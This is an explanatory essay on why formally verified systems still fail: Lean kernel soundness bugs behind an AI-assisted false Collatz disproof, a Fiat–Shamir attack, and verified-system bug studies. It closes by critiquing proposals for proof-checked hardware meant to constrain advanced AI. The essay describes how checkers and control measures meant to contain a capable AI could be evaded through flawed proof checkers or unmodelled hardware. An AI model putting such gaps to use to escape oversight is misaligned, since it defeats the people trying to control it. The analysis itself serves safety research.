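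The remaining example is less convincing. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, and hax's library does not define rotation. Symbolic Software argues that a program with the wrong rotation amounts would therefore still pass verification. This is true if the specification leaves out the rotations. But if it requires a rotation by 16 bits, F* cannot prove that a rotation by 15 gives the same result, so it would reject the faulty program.

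Symbolic Software acknowledges that hax works as intended for simple functions with bounded loops and precise specifications. It told the maintainers about the problems before publication and said the zero fuel could be fixed by changing one line. Closing other gaps, such as the way hax removes Rust's references, would require translating from a later stage of compilation, as the tool Aeneas does. Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify parts of its own library, SymCrypt, and has published its specifications and proofs for ML-KEM and SHA-3, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*.

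hax 0.4, a later release, can translate Rust into Lean with the help of Aeneas. On its blog, Cryspen links the release to the new ability of language models to write long Lean proofs, and describes using it to verify an implementation of SHA-3 for small devices.

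## Proof checkers that accepted false statements

Checking the proofs that Cryspen's build skipped would have helped only because F* rejects invalid proofs. If a proof checker accepts an invalid proof, usually nothing else catches the mistake. The danger is greatest when the proofs come from strangers. In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula designed a scheme for that situation.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

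Proof-carrying code, which Necula described in a 1997 paper of that name, is code delivered with a formal proof of its safety, which the receiving machine checks before running it. Necula and Peter Lee had first tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating-system kernel to select network traffic. A faulty filter could crash the whole machine, and checking every memory access while the filter runs would slow it down. Proof-carrying code moves the checking to the moment of delivery:

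1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example a list of the memory addresses that a program may read.
2. The sender compiles the program and annotates its loops with facts that hold on every pass.
3. The sender runs a tool called a verification-condition generator, which goes through the machine code and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The sender proves the formula, usually with an automatic prover, and sends the proof with the code.
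5. The receiver runs its own copy of the generator on the code and checks that the proof really proves the resulting formula.
6. If it does, the receiver runs the code at full speed.

Suppose a packet of n bytes starts at address a, and a filter may read only those bytes. Before reading byte number i at address a + i, the filter tests that i is at least 0 and less than n. The generator produces the formula

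*if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then a ≤ a + i and a + i < a + n,*

which is easy to prove. If somebody removes the test from the code in transit, the receiver's generator produces a formula without the conditions on i. That formula is false, so a sound checker will reject any proof of it.

The receiver has to trust the generator, the checker and the rules of the logic, but not the sender, the compiler or the prover. Suppose another filter reads four bytes at once after testing that i + 4 ≤ n. In 64-bit arithmetic, i = 2⁶⁴ − 4 makes i + 4 equal to 0, so the test succeeds and the filter reads the four bytes before the packet. If the generator treated i as an ordinary whole number, the receiver would accept this filter.

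Andrew Appel argued in 2001 that this was too much to trust. The generator was a large program, and the logic included special rules about the source language's data types, which the checker accepted as axioms. A mistake in one rule could let unsafe code through. In Appel's "foundational" version, the checker accepts only the axioms of a general logic and arithmetic. The rules about data types must be proved as theorems from a definition of what each machine instruction does. This version also needs no separate generator.

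In 2003 Appel and colleagues presented a system of this kind with a trusted computing base of less than 2,700 lines, about a tenth the size of earlier ones. Its proofs were much harder to write, and the receiver still had to trust the definitions of the instructions. The system's guarantees also depended on a small checker, as they would in the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

### How Lean checks a proof

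Proof assistants use a small trusted core for the same reason. *50 years of proof assistants* traces this design to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system in which only the core could create theorems, by applying rules of inference to axioms and earlier theorems.

Other parts of the system could search for proofs by any method, but a bug in them could not produce a false theorem. Edinburgh LCF did not need to store complete proofs, whereas Lean produces them, so other programs can check them again.

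In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. When a proof applies such a function, Lean's kernel checks that the input is a proof of A. It checks the entire proof this way, whether a person or a program wrote it. The statement False is a type that should have no objects. Every other statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

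Lean's kernel is small compared with the rest of the system, but it could still have bugs, so people have written independent checkers such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean's developers argue that a disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This works only if at least one of the kernels rejects the false proof.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

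On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is almost a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, accepted it.

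The disproof was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later, according to the project's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the fix in version 4.32.2 the same day, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of new types. A programmer can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. To process this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type and checks that instead. If the programmer uses a kind of list with an extra parameter that its contents never mention, the parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel did not check the parameter separately, so an attacker could hide a meaningless expression in it.

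The expression treated an object of one structure as if it belonged to an unrelated one, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, like reading the date from a record that contains only a name. This was enough to derive False. The published exploit also used two expressions with the same hash to bypass the kernel's cache, but NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail* describes this as a technique for reaching the flaw, not its cause.

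### Why both checkers failed

nanoda had a different bug. It did examine the hidden expression, but it did not check that the structure named in the expression matched the object. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

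A second checker is very useful against accidents. If each checker accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both accept only about one in a million. These odds do not apply to an attacker who searches for a flawed proof that both accept. Lean's bug made the search easier because the kernel ignored the parameter, so an attacker could fill it with whatever the other checker would accept.

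The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. This is fair for the Collatz case, because the current version of nanoda did not have the bug that the disproof needed. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) cites nanoda's acceptance as evidence that independent checking was not enough, but does not mention that nanoda had a separate bug.

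A checker can also be less independent than it looks. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the relevant method from the kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation".

Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests such checkers, later added the false proof to its tests. In its results from late November 2026, 31 of the 36 checkers rejected the proof, four declined to check it or ran out of time, and one accepted it. Developers had had time to fix their checkers since July, so these results do not show what the checkers would have done then. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the full test suite. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, but the suite can include only kinds of errors that somebody has already thought of.

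### Who was at risk

Ordinary Lean users were very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads source code checks the parameter, so an attacker had to bypass it with a metaprogram, which runs inside Lean and sends definitions directly to the kernel. Brossard points out that an attacker could hide a metaprogram in a software package that other projects import. The security company VulnCheck rated the bug's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10.

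The risk was greater for people who check proofs from untrusted sources, as the receiver of proof-carrying code does. The bug behind the Collatz disproof affected comparator, a tool Lean recommends for checking such proofs. An earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect comparator, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 of 22 July.

Brossard warned that organisations might have to recheck proofs they had used to certify security products. He also wrote in his advisory of 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, which conflicts with Lean's release notes.

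### What later audits found

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented on the bug that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such errors. He was soon right. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list several more soundness fixes, one of which affected users of comparator. In September, Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 described three further ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models:

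| Error | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| The answer to whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier questions | No |
| The kernel treated some types as "not a statement" when it could not tell | Yes |
| A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | No, because nanoda does not use that runtime |

The equality bug came from a shortcut meant to save time. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. For example, it may accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. After accepting the first two, the kernel put a, b and c into one group and from then on also accepted a = c. The same test could therefore give different results at different times, and an attacker could exploit this inconsistency to build a faulty definition.

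The second error is more worrying for anyone who relies on two checkers. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, a proof that an even number exists may use 2 or 4, and these two proofs count as equal. The kernel must therefore stop anyone from extracting the number from the proof, since 2 would then equal 4. It skipped this safeguard when it could not determine whether it was dealing with a statement. nanoda, the more independent of the two other checkers, also accepted the resulting proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, which had shared the official kernel's error in July, did not have this bug.

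The counter tracks how many references to an object exist, which determines when the runtime can reuse the object's memory. Overflowing it required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Like the buffer overflow that the lean-zip test found, this bug was in the runtime, not the logic. Lean now also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

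A proof checker can accept a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny "proof" of the theorem, which took Andrew Wiles years to prove. It exploited an error in a function that extracts part of a text string. For some inputs, the compiled function gave different results from its logical definition, and a proof that relies on compiled code can use such a difference to derive a contradiction.

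Lean's developers stress that the three September bugs required deliberately constructed input. None of these bugs gives a reason to doubt the theorems that mathematicians have honestly proved in Lean. But a kernel reliable enough for honest mathematicians may not be reliable enough to check proofs that an adversary writes. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

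### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Lean's developers could fix each of these bugs once they knew about it. The Fiat–Shamir method, which dates from 1986, has a different kind of weakness. Many digital signatures use the method, and so do the short proofs that some blockchains use to confirm long computations.

The method starts from an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions. Suppose the prover claims that a program, run on an input w, outputs two zeros. Let y₀ and y₁ be the program's true outputs, and let all arithmetic be modulo a large prime p. In simplified form, the proof works like this:

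1. The prover sends a commitment to w, a short string that prevents them from changing w later.
2. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to p − 1.
3. The prover shows, in further rounds, that (1 − r)·y₀ + r·y₁ = 0.

If both outputs are zero, the equation holds for every r. Otherwise it holds for at most one r, so a false claim passes the check with probability at most 1/p. The verifier must choose r after the prover commits, because a prover who knew r in advance could pick an input that satisfies the equation for that r.

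In the Fiat–Shamir version, the prover computes r as a hash of the program, the claim and the commitment, and computes all later questions the same way. The prover can then write down the whole proof at once, and anyone can check it by recomputing the hashes. The prover cannot freely choose r, because any change to the commitment gives a new, unpredictable hash.

If the hash function is a random oracle, this reasoning can be made into a theorem. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* shows that, for a large class of interactive proofs, a prover who queries the oracle Q times increases their chance of cheating successfully by a factor of at most Q + 1. If that chance was 2⁻¹²⁸, 2⁶⁰ queries raise it to at most about 2⁻⁶⁸.

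### Proving that 37 is zero

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard proof system of this type. It uses the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The core of the attack is that the prover picks a program that calculates the verifier's question itself. In simplified form, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the commitment to its own input w.
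2. It calculates the Fiat–Shamir hash from this commitment and the other public data, which the prover supplies as input. Call the result r′.
3. It outputs y₀ = r′ and y₁ = r′ − 1.

These two outputs can never both be zero, so the claim is false. The combination that the verifier checks is

(1 − r)·r′ + r·(r′ − 1) = r′ − r.

In the interactive version, the verifier's random r equals r′ with probability only 1/p. In the Fiat–Shamir version, r always equals r′, so the combination is zero. If r′ is 37, for example, the program outputs 37 and 36, and (−36)·37 + 37·36 = 0. The prover can complete the remaining steps honestly, because the equation it has to prove is true.

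The theorem about random oracles does not rule out this attack. In the model, the prover and the verifier can query the oracle, but the program the proof is about cannot contain it, because a random oracle has no code. A real hash function is a short public program that another program can easily include.

Khovratovich and colleagues also extended the attack to programs that look harmless. For any program and any output, they can construct a second program that always produces the same results as the first, yet "prove" that it produces the chosen output. Testing the second program's results therefore cannot reveal the attack.

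### From 1998 to 2025

The idea of using a hash function's own code against it goes back to *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, which Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi published in 1998. They modified a secure signature scheme so that, roughly, the signer first tests whether the message is a program that computes the hash function's output on that same message. If it is, the signer reveals the secret key.

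Nobody can write such a program for a random oracle except by extraordinary luck, so the modified scheme is as secure as the original in that setting. But if the scheme uses a real hash function, the attacker can submit the function's code as the message. Replacing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit the new function's code instead.

No sensible designer would include this test, so many cryptographers regarded the result as a curiosity. In 2003 Goldwasser and Kalai found a similar counterexample for Fiat–Shamir, again using a scheme built to fail. The 2025 attack is more disturbing because it works against a standard proof system. It relies on a specially built program whose output is being proved, but a general-purpose proof system is supposed to work for any program.

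### Limits and defences

The attacker has to choose or influence the program. Users who wrote their own program, or carefully read someone else's, would be at little risk, because few legitimate programs need to compute the proof system's own hash.

One innocent reason for a program to calculate the Fiat–Shamir hash is recursion, in which the program checks an earlier proof and the prover then proves that this check succeeded. Blockchains use recursion to combine many proofs into one. Checking a Fiat–Shamir proof requires calculating the hash, so a hash calculation does not show that a program is malicious.

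One defence is to use a hash function too complex for the programs that the proof system allows. GKR works best for computations with few successive steps, so a hash that needs more steps than the system allows would block the simple version of the attack. But it would also block recursion, and designers often choose simple hash functions because programs can calculate them efficiently.

The verifier can also go back to asking random questions, which stops the attack completely. But the proof then convinces only someone who took part or who trusts that the verifier's questions were random, so it is much less useful on a blockchain. A third approach is to prove Fiat–Shamir secure with a particular real hash function. Since 2019 cryptographers have done this for some protocols, using assumptions related to the one behind Kyber, but not for every protocol in use.

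### A missing check and an impossible component

The assumption that Lean's kernel is correct was false in July 2026, but it could become true. The postmortem attributes the problem to Lean's implementation, not its underlying theory. Each fix removes a way to prove False, and in principle someone could remove the last one, possibly without anyone knowing.

A hash function can never be a random oracle, because every hash function has code. Choosing a different hash function only changes which programs are dangerous. Designers can at best exclude those programs or replace the random-oracle assumption with a weaker one that a real function can satisfy.

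The assumption behind Fiat–Shamir has caused less trouble here than the assumption that Lean's checker was correct, even though the first is always false and the second might have been true. The Lean bug let an attacker prove any statement, including one chosen by somebody else. The Fiat–Shamir attack works only if the victim first accepts a program that the attacker has prepared. That requirement doesn't protect somebody who receives both the program and the proof from a stranger, as in proof-carrying code.

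## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Lean's kernel, a proof-checking tool, was itself faulty, while the Fiat–Shamir method failed because of an idealised component. The other possible sources of failure in a proved system are the attacker model (including side channels), the specification, the unverified code and the hardware.

| Case | What the proof was about | Place of the failure | Assumption stated beforehand? | Theorem still true? | Repair |
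|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-OAEP, Manger's attack | Secrecy against chosen ciphertexts | Attacker model | No | Yes | Careful programming; a later proof includes the leak |
| Kyber, KyberSlash | Secrecy against chosen ciphertexts | Attacker model | In general terms | Yes | Corrected code |
| SSH, attack of 2009 | Secrecy and integrity | Attacker model | No | Yes | Counter mode and a larger model |
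| SSH, Terrapin | Secrecy and integrity | Attacker model | Only in separate pseudocode | Yes | Counters restart with encryption |
| WPA2, KRACK | Secret session key; secure packet encryption | Specification | Yes, that nonces never repeat | Yes | Devices refuse to reinstall a key |
| QKD, blinded detectors | Secrecy of the key | Hardware | Only implicitly | Yes | Patched detectors, or protocols that do not trust them |
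| seL4, cache crash | Functional correctness | Hardware | Yes | Yes | Corrected kernel |
| seL4, timing channels | Confidentiality | Attacker model | Yes | Yes | Time protection, still experimental |
| CompCert, front end | Same behaviour after compilation | Unverified code | Yes | Yes | Corrected code and a partly extended proof |
| lean-zip, buffer overflow | Decompression restores the data | Unverified code | In general terms | Yes | Corrected runtime |
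| libcrux, SHA-3 fallback | Functional correctness | Unverified code | Yes, inside the proofs | Yes | Corrected code |
| HACL*, two wrong specifications | Functional correctness | Specification | In general terms | Yes | Corrected specifications, code and proofs |
| Lean, Collatz disproof | A counterexample exists | Tools | Yes | Never established | Corrected kernel |
| Fiat–Shamir with GKR | False claims almost never pass | Idealised component | Yes | Yes | None in general; designers can restrict programs or change the assumption |

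The theorem stayed true in 13 of these 14 cases. The table leaves out OCB2 and the ML-KEM modules whose proofs Cryspen's build skipped, because they had no valid, checked proof to begin with.

Five of the failures were in the attacker model, more than anywhere else. But these cases are known because somebody found a failure, so they cannot show how often proved systems fail or where most of their bugs are. To learn that, researchers have to choose the systems before looking for bugs.

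### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this for three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In such systems, several computers keep copies of the same data, which have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or duplicated. All three were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs and had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code each.

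The researchers read the code and the specifications. They also ran the servers with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months on this and found 16 bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it emptied the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose one user sets an entry to "NA" and then to "Request", and a second user reads "Request" and writes "Reply" in another entry. If a duplicate of the first update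 arrives late, a third user sees "Reply" next to "NA", which Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out.

One of the eleven was a crash in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. A function called itself once for every log entry that a slow server had missed, and after about 500,000 missed requests it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The servers did so anyway, but the program still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to switch this feature off. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

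The other three bugs were in verification tools. IronFleet came with a prover that crashed because of incompatible libraries. Another tool misread the error message and reported every program as verified, even those with false assertions. The serious tool bugs were outside the core that handles proofs, unlike the Lean bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports about four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Their explanation for finding no bugs in the verified protocols is that a verified component can violate its proved property only if the code is wrong and the specification or the verifier is also wrong in a way that hides the mistake.

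Verifying only the design does not give this protection. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but programmers still make mistakes when they turn it into code, as Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* points out. (Antithesis sells software testing.)

Some of the pattern may reflect where the researchers looked. They excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so their results are not evidence that bugs there are rare. Jones (2017) objected in a mailing-list discussion of the study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. This is a good objection, and the study does not address it.

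About 69% of the bugs were in or around unverified code, both in this study and in Kobeissi's newer count for cryptographic libraries. Neither is a random sample, and the close match is probably a coincidence.

Much of this code is easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the trusted parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. One of its tools checks specifications by disabling parts of a program at random. If the damaged program still passes verification, the specification may be missing a requirement.

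### Stated and unnoticed assumptions

When developers state an assumption, people know where to look for failures. In November 2012, seL4's developers completed their proof of confidentiality. In describing its limits, they warned that the kernel might not clear some part of a processor that it never reads, and that two programs could use this to communicate. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month, on the same processor for which the developers had verified seL4. The developers then used a detailed model of the processor to prove that the kernel cleared everything it needed to. Nobody had to suffer an attack for the channel to be found. OAEP's theorem included no comparable warning about the size check.

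But a stated assumption can also conceal a bug for years, as seL4's assumption about cache maintenance did.

Other assumptions are public but very hard to find. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof about Arm processors that relies on a model about 7,000 lines long. According to the processor manual, certain results are "unknown" and may change from moment to moment, but the model gives them all the same fixed value. One could therefore prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false for real processors. Murray and van Oorschot consider this harmless for the property that the researchers actually proved, but they had to read both the model and the manual carefully to reach that conclusion.

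Few users will do this work. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project explained on its website why the proofs do not guarantee this.

### Closing a gap or moving it

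Fixing a bug can make an assumption true, as with Lean's kernel, but no fix can make the random-oracle assumption true. Other idealisations can come close enough to the truth to be useful. For example, error correction doesn't make memory perfect, but it makes a stray cosmic ray much less likely to change the memory's contents.

Researchers closed some gaps by extending the proof, as Paterson and Watson did for SSH in counter mode and CompCert's main developer did for numeric conversions.

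Other repairs moved the gap between proof and reality to another component. Constant-time programming stops many timing leaks in the source code, but users then depend on the compiler. Verifying the compiled program leaves them dependent on the processor. Measurement-device-independent QKD removes the need to trust the detectors but not the light sources. Such a change can still be worthwhile, because Alice can probably protect her own light source better than Bob can protect a detector that has to accept light from outside.

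A proof can also change the system it is about, or end up describing a system that nobody uses. Murray and van Oorschot discuss WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. Dowling and Paterson could not prove its key exchange secure by standard methods, so they added a message and proved the modified protocol secure. Their proof left unclear whether the original was insecure or just hard to analyse. Anyone who adopted the modified version would get a slower protocol, perhaps with no gain in security.

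Worse, a designer may remove a protection because the proof does not seem to need it. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of HMQV, a method for agreeing on keys. Its designer, Krawczyk, made it faster by leaving out a check on public keys that an older method used to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof turned out to have flaws, and the old attack worked against some versions of HMQV.

### Losing secrets and losing control

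Most of the attacks on cryptography revealed secrets. The worst seL4 bug and possibly the overflow in Lean's runtime let an attacker take control of a machine. Secrecy is usually harder to prove, because a secret may leak through anything that depends on it and that an attacker can measure, including heat, power use and time. To take control, an attacker has to change something, and designers can list the ways to change a computer's memory more completely than the ways to observe it. Rowhammer shows that even this list can be incomplete.

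The damage also differs. A published secret cannot be made secret again. Loss of control can sometimes be reversed, as when the owner of a hijacked server shuts it down and reinstalls its software, but a hijacked helicopter can crash before anyone has time to react. A leak can also lead to loss of control, since an attacker who steals an administrator's password can use it to take over the system. A proof that programs cannot overwrite each other's data is therefore less reassuring if a timing channel can reveal the password.

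### Ten assumptions at 99 per cent

Suppose a guarantee depends on ten assumptions, each 99% likely to hold. If they are independent, the probability that all ten hold is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, or 90.4%.

If the ten assumptions are not independent, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, 10 × 1% = 10%, so all ten hold with a probability of at least 90%. The probability that all ten hold is exactly 90% if no two ever fail together, and 99% if they always fail together.

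If a hundred assumptions are each 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 36.6% if they are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. To be 99% sure that ten assumptions all hold, without assuming independence, one needs to be 99.9% sure of each.

This is the probability that the theorem applies, not that the system is secure. A system may stay secure after an assumption fails because no attacker can exploit the failure. It may also be insecure even though all ten assumptions hold, because the proof depends on an eleventh that nobody noticed and that is false.

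A figure like 99% also rarely has a clear basis. An engineer can estimate how often a part wears out by watching many such parts, but an attacker looks for the conditions under which an assumption fails. The calculation in Lean's runtime, for example, overflowed for only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ sizes that a file could specify. A randomly chosen size would trigger the bug about once in 770 quadrillion attempts. Years of normal use would therefore have suggested that the runtime was practically perfect, but an attacker could trigger the bug by writing one of the 24 sizes into the file.

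The relevant probability is that of an attacker finding and using such a case. It depends on how much the attacker stands to gain and how good their tools are, and both can change after the proof is finished. An attacker can also examine all ten assumptions and exploit the weakest. Murray and van Oorschot discuss attempts to estimate the probability that software is perfect, but doubt that such estimates are possible for security without large amounts of data.

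They also ask how much a proof is worth after one of its assumptions fails. Strictly speaking, the theorem then guarantees nothing. For instance, seL4's confidentiality theorem assumes that devices cannot interrupt running programs, because the kernel doesn't isolate one program's interrupts from another's. Some users need interrupts and only want to keep the programs' memory separate. A weaker theorem covering only memory may well be true, but nobody had proved it when the two wrote. They expect a large verification project to keep some of its value in such cases, but know of no way to measure how much.

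### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem–proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. In their later survey, they accept that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and force researchers to be precise. But they object to calling the result a proof of security and prefer "argument", because most people take a proved theorem to be certain and beyond question.

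In 2001 Krawczyk proved that TLS combined CBC encryption and authentication securely, and he told users that existing implementations were safe. His model left out padding. In 2003 other researchers showed how to recover parts of messages by finding out whether a server had rejected the padding or the authentication tag. TLS 1.1 made the two kinds of rejection much harder to distinguish. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved this version secure, provided that attackers cannot distinguish them at all. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson used the small timing difference that remained for another attack. TLS 1.3 abandoned CBC.

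Koblitz and Menezes also criticise proofs whose assumptions or numbers make them nearly worthless. One encryption scheme came with a reduction to a new problem about quadratic equations, which was supposed to take at least 2⁸⁰ steps to solve. Other researchers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes with one set of parameters and 30 minutes with another. A theorem about Learning With Errors, the family of problems that includes Kyber's, turns any fast solver into a solver for a different lattice problem that many researchers believe to be hard. For one reasonable choice of parameters, the second solver takes 2⁵⁰⁴ times as long as the first, so the theorem gives no practical assurance.

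Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calls their claims "utterly wrong". He argues that when a scheme with a proof fails, the cause is usually an inadequate definition of security. One early definition required only that an attacker cannot find the key, so a scheme that never uses its key and sends the message unencrypted would meet it.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton tells a similar story in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), although he thinks Koblitz has a point. A colleague had written a formula meant to express that his operating system leaked no information. Lipton showed that every function satisfies the formula, so proving it would not have shown whether the system leaked information. The colleague replied that he would have to find another formula.

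Goldreich thinks rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other field. Designers have good intuitions about how their system normally behaves, but an attacker will try to put it into an abnormal state. He also thinks that, although a proof has to assume something, this is better than assuming that the whole system is secure. A simple assumption, such as that some calculations are hard to reverse, is much easier to judge than a claim about a complicated protocol.

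Damgård, who also responded to the 2004 paper, is more conciliatory and asks both theoreticians and practitioners to think harder about what the theorems mean in practice.

The two sides agree about definitions more than their tone suggests, since Koblitz and Menezes also list inadequate definitions among the main ways in which proofs go wrong. Whether anyone can write an adequate definition is a harder question. Goldreich holds that the only justifiable assumptions about attackers concern their computing power. The definition that OAEP meets follows this advice in allowing any efficient attacker, but it also assumes a limit on what the attacker can observe. That assumption turned out to be false, and Manger's attack needs very little computing power because it uses information that the definition assumes the attacker can't see.

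Goldreich's case is stronger on artificial counterexamples. He warns against dismissing a counterexample as contrived, because what is contrived in one setting may be natural in another. The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir supports this warning. Goldreich wanted to abolish the random oracle because people had begun to treat a rough check as proof of security. Oddly, although he is the one defending rigorous proofs, he is much more suspicious of the random oracle than his two opponents, who consider it fairly harmless and have so far been right about its practical record.

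### What a proof is good for

Murray and van Oorschot describe several uses of a proof, of which the most familiar is the conditional guarantee. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, said the kernel's proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation".

Trying to prove a property is also a way to look for bugs, because it requires going through every case and may reveal a bug long before the proof is finished. Even an incomplete proof can therefore be useful, although it guarantees nothing. For example, seL4's developers found problems while extending their proofs to new configurations.

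Proofs also have commercial uses. A company can advertise a verified product, and a buyer can cite the proof to defend the purchase if something goes wrong, even if neither believes the guarantee. These benefits do not depend on the proof's assumptions being true, so neither party has much reason to check them.

The difference between a guarantee and an exploration matters most when an assumption fails. The guarantee lapses, at least until somebody proves a theorem that doesn't need the assumption. But the bugs that people found and fixed during the proof stay fixed, so an attacker who gets around the theorem still cannot exploit them.

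## What the cases imply for guarantees about AI

The proofs described so far protect programs and messages against people with good tools. A guarantee about advanced AI may have to hold against a system smarter than everyone who worked on the proof. Two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, aim at such guarantees. They make some claims with stated conditions and some without, and the earlier cases mostly count against those without.

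### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro build on Necula's proof-carrying code. They propose "provably compliant hardware", which would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet a specification, and "provable contracts", secure devices that check that a formal rule is met before they let a machine act. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design program, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the scheme could stop the attack at any of these stages.

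They expect the programs with proofs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would rewrite them as this code. An AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, and people would stay in charge of the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that an AI, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". The part about falsehoods is correct as long as the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth. But an attacker only needs an invalid proof that the checker accepts, and Lean's kernel accepted one in July 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for another system, Metamath, that takes only 300 lines of Python. A program that short is much easier to get right, but it still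 needs a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor that work.

Whether something is "provably impossible" for a machine depends on how the proof models the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write as if it didn't, as when they compare their hardware's guarantees to immutable laws of physics. Elsewhere they list the guarantee's requirements, including precise formal models of the hardware and of the adversary's capabilities. They also count tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

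They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety requires a proof. The theorem says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful AI may well find out how.

In a finite mathematical description of a machine, a safety property can either be proved or be violated. Suppose a controller has 1,000 possible states, and we list all those it can reach from the start. If the list includes a dangerous state, the property can be violated. Otherwise, the list is a proof that the property holds. But the list covers only states reachable through the transitions in the description, so it misses attacks such as Rowhammer, which flips bits through a transition that nobody included. The argument also shows only that a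 proof exists if the property holds, so a system that nobody has proved safe may still be safe.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

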